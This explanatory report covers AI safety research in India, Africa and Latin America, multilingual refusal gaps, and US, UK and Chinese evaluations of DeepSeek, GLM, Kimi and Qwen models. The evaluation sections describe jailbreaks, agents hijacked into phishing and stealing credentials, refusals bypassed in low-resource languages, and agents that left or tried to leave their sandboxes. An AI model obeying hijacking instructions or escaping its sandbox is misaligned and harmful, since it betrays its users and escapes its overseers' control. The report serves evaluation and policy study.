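India, Africa and Latin America have almost no frontier AI developers, so researchers there mostly study models that companies elsewhere have built. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of safety institutes, which has no members from South Asia or Latin America. In their publications, researchers from these regions differ from American and British researchers mainly over which harms are urgent and what conditions AI systems will face, and much less over why AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

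### India's safety institute and guidelines

India published more AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 than any country except the United States, China, Germany and the United Kingdom, but its government did not announce a safety institute until January 2025. NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025) describes the institute's purpose as helping researchers and developers produce safety tools and procedures.

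The institute has a hub-and-spoke structure. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), universities, research institutes and companies join a central hub and take on projects for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. The minister presented the institute alongside an offer of more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. IndiaAI invited organisations to apply as partners by 9 June 2025 and offered grants for their work.

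The institute advises but does not regulate. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* reports that participants in a consultation agreed it should have no regulatory powers, unlike the EU's AI Office. Some thought a clear division of roles would help companies trust it.

India's electronics and IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, they set out seven principles, or "sutras", and a "techno-legal" approach, which combines law with technical safeguards. The guidelines also create an AI Governance Group and a committee of technology and policy experts. Pitch's *MeitY Unveils AI Governance Guidelines Under IndiaAI Mission* quotes S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, on the importance of using existing laws, and Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's chief scientific adviser, on the principle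 "Do No Harm".

Existing law works best for harms with an identifiable victim and a company within reach of Indian courts. Social media platforms, for example, must promptly remove misinformation and deepfakes or face liability, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). Existing law gives India little influence over a foreign laboratory whose unreleased model escapes from a test.

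India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* announced a preparatory meeting in Chennai in December 2025 on "safe, trusted, and inclusive AI". The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park, had "Safety" in its title, so the change to "Impact" suggests a broader agenda.

### Toward an African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), is the fullest African statement on the subject. Most of its 25 authors work at African institutions, though a few are at Oxford, Cambridge or the University of Luxembourg. Canadian and British development agencies funded the project.

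Segun and colleagues take three categories of risk from the first *International AI Safety Report* and apply them to Africa. Their examples of malicious use include the altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 elections and dependence on American and Chinese technology companies. Their examples of malfunction include Meta's failure to catch hate speech during the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. Systemic risk covers job losses and environmental damage, such as electronic waste.

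The section on jobs differs most from mainstream safety research. Kenya, Ghana and other English-speaking countries have spent a decade attracting outsourced office work, which brings Ghana about $200 million. A chatbot that answers customers' questions accurately would pass most safety tests, but it could put a call centre in Accra out of business by working as its developer intended. Segun and colleagues worry that powerful countries will overlook such effects because they focus on technical safety.

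Segun and colleagues measure what African countries are doing with the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries by the South Africa-based Global Center on AI Governance. Its researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. They found some evidence of activity on "safety, accuracy and reliability" in 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed (26.8%). Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds of activity.

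The index has a low threshold for evidence. Kenya's evidence includes a digital master plan that calls for a future AI strategy to ensure safety, which is much less than testing a model. But the index also misses the African Union's AI strategy and South Africa's draft policy framework, both from 2024, because data collection ended in November 2023. It is therefore better evidence of how few countries had started by 2023 than of the current situation.

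Segun and colleagues propose five measures:

- AI policies that protect the human rights of the people most exposed to harm
- an African AI safety institute, with enough computing power to test frontier models
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years

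A smaller version of the second proposal followed within months. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes a research centre at the University of Cape Town, run with the Global Center on AI Governance. The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists tools for detecting disinformation in African languages, studies of AI-related violence against women, and more computing power for researchers. The hub's *Impact & Outcomes* page mentions at least six publications and training for more than 20 researchers, but leaves unclear whether these are targets or results.

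Canada and Britain also fund the hub, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. This raises the question of who sets its priorities, but the African agenda is somewhat reassuring because it received British funding and still criticises the kind of technical focus that Britain's own institute has.

Control over tests is a more practical problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines three evaluation projects in Africa and finds that only one included risks defined from African contexts. In that project, the network's joint test of AI agents, Kenya contributed fraud tasks that covered such risks. Another project, Uhura, translated English benchmarks, which may carry over Western assumptions about what a model should know or refuse.

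### ILINA and the size of a severe harm

The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers and is closer to the American and British organisations that work on catastrophic risk. In its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the programme invites applicants to work on how advanced AI could transform the long-term future. In *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, it also asks for projects that turn evaluation results and data from African countries into policy advice. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a fundraising appeal for the programme, was $79,950 short of its goal, which is less than the cost of seven of the $12,000 stipends the programme wanted to pay.

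ILINA's researchers led the most detailed African work on severe risks. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that a test may be sound where its designers live but miss dangers elsewhere. They compare this to the worldwide malaria campaign that began in 1955. Sustained spraying eliminated the disease in many regions, but the campaign failed in Africa, where health systems were too weak to support it.

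The same problem could arise in health care. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If a model recommended too high a dose for a child, a pharmacist in a large London hospital would probably notice. A rural clinic may have one nurse and nobody to give a second opinion, and only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. A test that measures only how often the model is wrong would not show that its errors are more likely to harm patients in the rural clinic.

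Ireri and colleagues also propose defining severe harm as damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer instead to damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would equal about 6% of Britain's annual output but 150% of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya long before it reached the companies' threshold.

| Source of the threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
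|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | at least $1 billion |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues, for Kenya | thousands, or hundreds within weeks | about $6.5 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues, for São Tomé and Príncipe | thousands, or hundreds within weeks | about $41 million |

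The proposal would make the companies' tests far more relevant to small economies. For Kenya, however, its thresholds for economic damage and deaths are less strict than those in the two American state laws. It also adjusts the economic threshold to the size of the country but not the death threshold, although a thousand deaths would be a much greater disaster for São Tomé than for Nigeria.

The definition also requires that the harm be sudden and that it would not have happened without frontier AI. The slow loss of outsourcing jobs would fail the first condition, and much political disinformation would fail the second, because people spread it without AI too. Many of the harms in the African agenda therefore fall outside ILINA's definition, even though Cecil Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock co-wrote both papers. African researchers, like American ones, hold differing views of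 AI safety.

Ireri and colleagues found no distinctively African form of misalignment. Developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar model designs, so a model that learns to exploit a badly chosen goal could do so in any country. African conditions may expose the fault sooner, for example when a model processes a language or a kind of record that was rare in its training data. Misalignment research from San Francisco is therefore useful in Nairobi, but models used in Nairobi may need different safety tests.

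Other African groups are small and mostly focus on training. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* reports that a volunteer team taught 40 people from six countries, 22 of whom finished the course. AI Safety Hub NG's *Young African researchers working on AI* sets out plans for groups at four to six Nigerian universities. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, claims that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". The African agenda alone has more than ten authors at African institutions, so the claim can be true only under a narrow definition of safety work.

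### Latin America

Much less safety work is documented in Latin America, and it consists mainly of individual academics advising international projects. Brazil and Chile each nominated a computer scientist to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 24 senior advisers, including Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. None of the 24 is listed with an African institution.

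Research on bias shows a similar shortage. Shrestha and colleagues, based mainly in Nepal, looked at 692 papers and found that Latin America, Africa and South Asia were underrepresented among authors and in international collaborations. India had authors on 25 of the papers, more than any other country in these regions.

Advisory seats and bibliographies are a poor way to find small research groups, particularly those that publish in Spanish or Portuguese. Latin American institutions have little visibility in international safety research, but this evidence does not establish how many people in the region work on the subject.

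### Safety in English and in African languages

Safety research is concentrated in a few countries, and this has a measurable effect on how safely models respond in different languages. Developers test their models mostly in English, and a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in a low-resource language, one with little digital text for training. Researchers reported this weakness in GPT-4 in 2023. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) cites that work and a 2025 review by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research: From Measuring the Language Gap to Mitigating It*.

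*LSR* (2026) compares how often models refuse matching harmful prompts in English and four West African languages. Models refused about 90% of the prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in the other languages. Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, three of the region's main languages, each have tens of millions of native speakers.

This gap is much wider than in the safety institutes' joint test, where results in most languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

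A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still fail to help with it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Three open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, never refused a Yoruba prompt. But the models often understood Yoruba so poorly that their answers did little harm. That protection will disappear as models get better at Yoruba, unless their safeguards also improve. This is possible, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and resisted most attacks in all three.

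Poor language skills can also make a model look safe. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, even a model without safety training had a very high refusal rate because it could not write fluent Hausa. In the Yoruba study, poor language skills went with no refusals. The difference may partly come from how each study classified garbled answers. *AfriGuard* (2026) also warns that a badly written answer can look like a refusal. A refusal rate in these languages means little without a separate measure of whether the model understood the question.

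*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation for part of the gap. It reports that models can represent a request as harmful internally and still fail to refuse it. Across six low-resource languages, models refused 43.9% of harmful requests on average. A correction raised this to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. If the finding holds more widely, developers may not have to teach a model what is dangerous from scratch in every language. However, the tests used translated prompts, which may sound unnatural or have a different meaning in another culture.

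Other fixes involve trade-offs. In the Hausa study, training a model to imitate good answers made it more fluent, while training it to prefer better answers over worse ones made its refusals more precise. No version was safe, helpful and fluent at once. The study recommends having people write safety data directly in African languages, because translated examples carry over the assumptions of the original.

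Testing one language at a time may also miss how people ordinarily use AI. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that many people mix languages, such as Hindi and English, within a conversation. It treats the resulting failures as a question of fairness because they fall mostly on already marginalised communities.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Some critics say that research on catastrophic risk neglects people whom AI already harms. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a "complete absence" in the AI safety literature of attempts to address anti-Black harm. It argues that the field's idea of humanity leaves Black people out, so a programme to save humanity from catastrophe may not be meant to save everyone. An ethicist writing in the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) makes the same point by asking whose water will cool a data centre and whose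 job will disappear.

The finding of a complete absence depends on what counts as safety literature. Researchers have studied racial bias in detail, but mostly as AI ethics or fairness. One well-known study, which the African agenda cites, found that facial-analysis software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The criticism is stronger when it is about attention and money. If governments build institutes for "AI safety" and define it narrowly, research on racial harm may get less of both, however much of it exists.

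Others put development ahead of both kinds of safety. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examine a version of this argument in which AI safety is a luxury good that a country can afford only after it has met basic needs.

Many African governments seem to act on this view. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 official statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with national AI strategies, and graded how much weight each gave to development and safety. All 13 countries with a strategy in their table put a high emphasis on development, but six put a low emphasis on safety. Morocco and Nigeria scored highest on safety. Official statements sometimes gave safety less weight than the same country's strategy did. Ethiopia's strategy, for example,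 scored medium to high on safety, but its statements scored low.

These grades depend on the researchers' judgement, and a government's strategy does not show what it does in practice. The clearest pattern is that governments discussing risk wrote about disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs. They paid very little attention to the concentration of power in a few companies or to AI systems that escape human oversight.

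Iluobe and Selvan reject the argument that AI safety is a luxury because disinformation and surveillance are already harming Africans, and because large technology companies encourage governments to see safety as an obstacle to growth. The first reason justifies government action on present harms, but not spending on catastrophic risks. Their case for addressing catastrophic risks is that rules and infrastructure are hard to change later, so countries that stay out of the discussion now may have to live with other countries' choices.

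A stronger reply is that poorer countries are also exposed to the harm AI could cause. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid would not be confined to the countries that build AI, and poorer countries would have fewer doctors, smaller financial reserves and weaker institutions to deal with it. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* therefore calls for more African researchers and more evidence on local effects. The weakness of this reply is that poorer countries have little influence over the companies that build AI. Benin cannot make an American company delay a model, however worried its government is, so money spent on hospitals or electricity may protect its people better than money spent on AI research.

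That weakness counts against copying the British institute in every country, but much less against preparing for failures. Better disease surveillance would help in a natural epidemic as well as in one that someone started with AI. A tool that detects incitement in Hausa would be useful at the next election and in a larger crisis. A government can do this kind of work without deciding whether present or catastrophic harms matter more.

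Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* warns that African safety researchers who use open-weight models depend on the companies that release them. Without access to a model's weights, researchers can test its answers but not study its internals. If governments restricted open releases to prevent a biological attack, African countries would benefit too, but their researchers would lose one of the few ways they have to examine advanced models.

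## DeepSeek and other Chinese models under three sets of evaluators

American, British and China-based evaluators have all tested leading Chinese models. Where they measured the same thing, their results were mostly similar. The American and British government institutes, for example, agree closely on how far Chinese models trail American ones at hacking. The evaluators differ more in what they test and what they count as a failure. Officials and analysts have drawn conclusions about China that go well beyond the scores.

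### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI, the US government's testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required it to evaluate frontier models from China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

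DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

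The two ratios are hard to interpret without the rates behind them. An agent that falls for 12% of attacks is 12 times as vulnerable as one that falls for 1%, and an agent that falls for 60% is 12 times as vulnerable as one that falls for 5%. But a company that might accept a 12% rate for minor tasks would hardly accept 60%.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the rates behind the political test. CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and English, and measured the share of Party talking points their answers reflected. The American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. R1-0528 scored 25.7% in Chinese and 15.9% in English.

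Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The phrase "adversary AI" also appeared in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction describing the evaluation as confirmation that "PRC models are easier to subvert".

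CAISI had tested three models from one company. The reaction in Axios extended the result to all Chinese models, and Lutnick extended it to all foreign models, which would include untested ones from France or Canada. A reader can accept the 94% figure without accepting either generalization.

### CAISI's later tests

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, on a larger set of political questions. In December 2025 CAISI reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic.

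Its first evaluation of 2026 covered capability and cost but not safeguards. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. To estimate this lag, CAISI treats models as students who sit the same exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

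p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the release dates of Chinese and American models with similar ability. It converts ability into points. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 90% of the time.

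The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 varies widely by subject. Both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but on a private software test V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The "eight months behind" figure is an average across subjects, so it describes neither result well.

DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as putting V4 three to six months behind the best models. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's benchmark results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI may have read the benchmarks fairly, but its account makes DeepSeek look more boastful than it was in its paper.

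In July 2026, CAISI tested the capabilities and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The safety results were mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for stronger attacks, the model resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

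### The British institute's tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The comparison covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, for skill levels from technically minded beginner to specialist with over ten years' experience. It also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on simulated networks without help.

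On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. UK AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests.

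Overall, UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A shorter lag gives companies and governments less time to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills. The institute also reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests, since V4 Pro refused only a few tasks and the testers easily overcame those refusals.

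The British analysis groups models by whether their weights are public. The concern it raises is that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, which would apply equally to an American model. CAISI groups models by country, even when it reports similar results.

CAISI and the British institute then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a public test of how well a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, it scored 32%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

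Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attack, so one success in ten does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. The result does suggest that a small business with poor security should worry about Kimi K3, even though better American models exist.

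### Chinese-based evaluators

Concordia AI has tested models on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, giving each model the same standard tools and a limit of 30 interactions. Remler combines these scores with CAISI's and with companies' own figures. On his reading, Chinese models from R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking could handle simple security tests but needed human guidance for complex ones. GPT-5 could do some of the harder work alone. CAISI's CyBench results fit this, with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

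These tests are not completely independent. Concordia AI ran its tests in Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which CAISI also used for its 2026 evaluations. Shared software makes the results easier to compare, but a flaw in it could affect all three evaluators.

Concordia AI ran biological and chemical tests for Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025 and could not rule out that most of the models, both Chinese and foreign, had passed the early-warning level. This finding is less favourable to Chinese developers than one might expect from an organisation in Beijing.

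Results from the state think tank CAICT are much harder to use. Remler calls them cursory, and most don't name the model tested, so outsiders can't compare a CAICT score for DeepSeek with CAISI's. The same objection would apply to an American institute that withheld model names.

Chinese academics have also built two tests, ChineseSafe and ChiSafetyBench, that check whether a model classifies text as safe or unsafe in line with Chinese regulations. GPT-4o scored well and DeepSeek-R1 scored much better. CAISI would probably count some of the same behaviour as censorship. Here the evaluator's country changes the verdict, because Chinese regulations define agreement with the Party's line as safe and CAISI defines it as a fault. The two sides still agree that DeepSeek's models follow that line more closely than American models do.

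Company tests of Chinese agents also had similar results in both countries. The American start-up Frontier Security and China's Alibaba used different models and set-ups, but both reported agents that went outside their sandboxes or tried to.

### The findings by type of risk

| Risk | American tests | British tests | Chinese-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | GLM-5.2 level with a model 4 months older | GLM-5.2 level with models 4 to 7 months older | Chinese models behind GPT-5 on CyBench |
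| Help with cyberattacks | R1-0528 responded to 94% of jailbroken requests, American models to 8%; GLM-5.2 refused most direct requests but no long tasks | Few refusals from V4 Pro; Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it (joint test) | No comparable result for a named model |
| Biological misuse | GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than American models, fewer than other Chinese ones | None published for these models | Most models, Chinese and foreign, may have passed the early-warning level |
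| Hijacked agents | R1-0528 12 times as vulnerable as American models; GLM-5.2 resisted all public attacks tried | None published for these models | No comparable result for a named model |
| Political content | R1-0528 reflected 25.7% of Party talking points in Chinese, American models 1.4–3.6% | None published for these models | R1 followed Chinese content rules more closely than GPT-4o |
| Leaving the sandbox | Kimi K3 went to an outside website | None published for these models | GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 tried to leave |

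The evaluators agree most on hacking ability. CAISI and UK AISI both rated GLM-5.2 as comparable to Opus 4.6, although UK AISI used its own set of short tasks. Their later test of Kimi K3 adds less support because they ran it jointly, so the two governments endorsed a single result rather than producing separate ones.

The evaluators also agree that safeguards on Chinese open-weight models do little to stop them from helping with technical hacking. No evaluator reversed another's finding on any risk in the table, but several cells have no result, so the agreement covers much less than a full comparison would.

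Model version explains much of the variation within the American column. R1-0528 was easy to hijack in 2025, while GLM-5.2 was fairly resistant in 2026. Remler cites larger swings on a benchmark of harmful biological questions. When Tencent and ByteDance moved to reasoning models, their refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% and from 96% to 7%, respectively, then recovered in later releases. A buyer therefore can't reliably predict whether a model will refuse just from knowing that it is Chinese.

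Open weights explain part of the gap between the countries. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' added protections, such as filters that screen requests for dangerous topics. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding any. This matches how people get the models, because closed models come with their filters and downloaded ones don't. But CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 might give different results on Z.ai's own service.

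The test is a good guide for a hospital that installs GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and a weaker one for a student who uses Z.ai's website. It is also a poor comparison of how well Chinese and American engineers train models to refuse, because the American scores reflect both training and filters. Testing the American models with their filters off would isolate the effect of training, and CAISI already does this when it measures capability.

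Test design can change a result even when the evaluator and the model stay the same. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 looks cautious on 30 malicious requests but completely permissive on ten longer tasks, probably because the requests state a harmful purpose and the tasks do not. Its ExploitBench score rose from about 21% in CAISI's own report to 24% in the joint report two weeks later, which is a reason not to make much of gaps of two or three points.

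DeepSeek's relative cost depends on which models are compared, so three differing results can all be right. In 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53%. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with the much more expensive Opus 4.5 and found that, on tasks both solved reliably, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

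### From test results to conclusions about China

Remler's *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, uses scores like these to assess the leading Chinese developers. He argues that any capable AI system without safeguards poses some risks, but that the most significant ones come from China's political system. In his view, the Communist Party treats AI as an instrument of power, and no Chinese company can refuse the Party's requests for help.

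The hijacking result, for example, falls short of establishing this conclusion. CAISI found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Remler cites the figure several times and writes that Party rule "drives the embedding" of security vulnerabilities that serve the Party's interests.

CAISI's test cannot show who or what caused the weakness. If Party rule were the main cause, companies close to the state should produce models that are at least as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's. Remler himself says Z.ai has close ties to the government and earns much of its revenue from state-owned companies. Yet a month after his report appeared, CAISI found that none of the public attacks it tried worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into security, which would be a fault but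 not evidence that anyone planned the weakness.

The political conclusion has better support. CAISI ran the models on its own servers, so the answers came from the models and not from a filter in China. Chinese rules require AI services to reflect "core socialist values", which gives a clear reason for the result. Remler also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Party. This is some evidence of a link between politics and security, but it does not show that anyone intended the flaws.

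His claim that Chinese systems become more aligned with the Party with each newer and better model is weaker. DeepSeek's score in Chinese did rise from 9.3% for R1 to 25.7% for R1-0528. But Kimi K2 Thinking came out about six months after R1-0528, and CAISI found it about as censored in Chinese and less censored in English. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next scored only about 14% in Chinese. CAISI also warned against comparing its December scores directly with its September ones, because it had changed the questions.

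Remler repeated the claim more strongly in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* in August 2026, writing that CAISI had found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model in Chinese, English and other languages. But CAISI had described Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

*Red Lines* is also inconsistent about biology. Remler concludes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, but he also reports measurements showing that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biological questions. If those measurements are right, his conclusion cannot be literally true. He has a stronger, separate complaint about disclosure, which is that no Chinese technical paper mentions testing for biological risks.

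One of his charts is headed "A Widening Cyber Gap", but UK AISI found that the gap was narrowing. The chart uses each country's highest available score at each date, regardless of who produced it. Some American scores come from companies that tested their own models with their own agent software, which could exaggerate the American lead because better software raises a model's score on the same tasks. The chart also stops in April 2026, before GLM-5.2. The British estimate in months is better evidence on this point because one institute tested all the models in a similar way.

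Remler also makes arguments that do not depend on test scores. Chinese authorities may be able to access the data of people who use a model through a Chinese company's servers, and he names the intelligence and cybersecurity laws that oblige companies to cooperate. Because he can explain how those laws would create the risk, this doubt rests on evidence and not on nationality alone. It does not apply when a company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, although Remler thinks that even local use creates a harmful dependence on Chinese developers.

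He also makes a useful argument against judging Chinese models only by how far they trail American ones. A model that can attack a poorly defended network is dangerous to that network's owner whether it is three months behind or twelve. This argument is close to UK AISI's reasoning about open weights and does not depend on any theory about the Party.

### Objections to CAISI's framing

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, the harshest critic of the DeepSeek evaluation, calls it a political attack disguised as science. He openly makes uncensored AI models, so he has an interest in people seeing weak safeguards as harmless, but his arguments still need an answer.

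Hartford points out that CAISI found no backdoor and no sign that DeepSeek's weights send data to China. This is an important correction to the panic he saw online, but NIST's announcement does not report a backdoor. The hijacking result concerns a different danger, because an agent that runs entirely on a company's own computers can still obey a criminal's hidden instruction and send out the company's passwords. Hartford accepts that data sent to DeepSeek's own servers is a real concern, so he and Remler agree about hosted services.

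Hartford also objects that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, which tend to have fewer layers of protection. He is partly wrong about the 2025 evaluation, which included gpt-oss, an open-weight American model. However, NIST's announcement gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models, so readers can't tell from it how gpt-oss did. The objection is stronger against CAISI's 2026 safeguard tests, which compared Chinese open-weight models with closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing the Chinese models with an American open-weight model would help separate the effect of openness from the effect of country.

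Another complaint is that outsiders cannot repeat tests on private benchmarks. Evaluators usually keep a test private because a model may have seen a public test's answers in training. CAISI's results for V4 support that reason to some extent, since the model did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's unpublished ones. But outsiders still have to take private results on trust, and CAISI's malicious cyber requests, biological questions and hijacking tests are all private. The hacking results are easier to check because ExploitBench is public.

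Hartford is right that CAISI looked for only one government's narratives. The American models' low scores show that they seldom repeat the Communist Party's claims, but not whether they favour American ones. A fair test of political bias would also include questions on which the US government has an official position.

His last objection is that CAISI's mandate gives it a stake in the result. NIST has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's duties assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. These incentives are a fair reason to check CAISI's results carefully.

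The checks so far mostly favour CAISI, and Lutnick's language is a poor guide to the quality of its measurements. CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also published findings that help Chinese companies, including V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. British tests produced a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

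Incentives can also affect which results the public sees and when. Remler, who worked at the State Department, writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Officials who can delay a report could also withhold one because it suits them, even if its measurements are accurate.

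Remler proposes regular joint tests with allied governments, which he thinks would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as protectionism. Joint tests would help, but China could still object that all the testers were American allies. Concordia AI could already run a more convincing check because the models are open-weight. It could download the GLM-5.2 weights that CAISI used, run ExploitBench with the same settings and publish its score beside the American one.

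## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing the improvement of frontier AI so that safety work could keep up. Within two days, President Trump said such efforts could let China overtake the United States, and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal a plan to contain China. Trump and the newspaper mostly discussed which country a slowdown would help, and said little about whether the danger from AI was real.

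### The July letter

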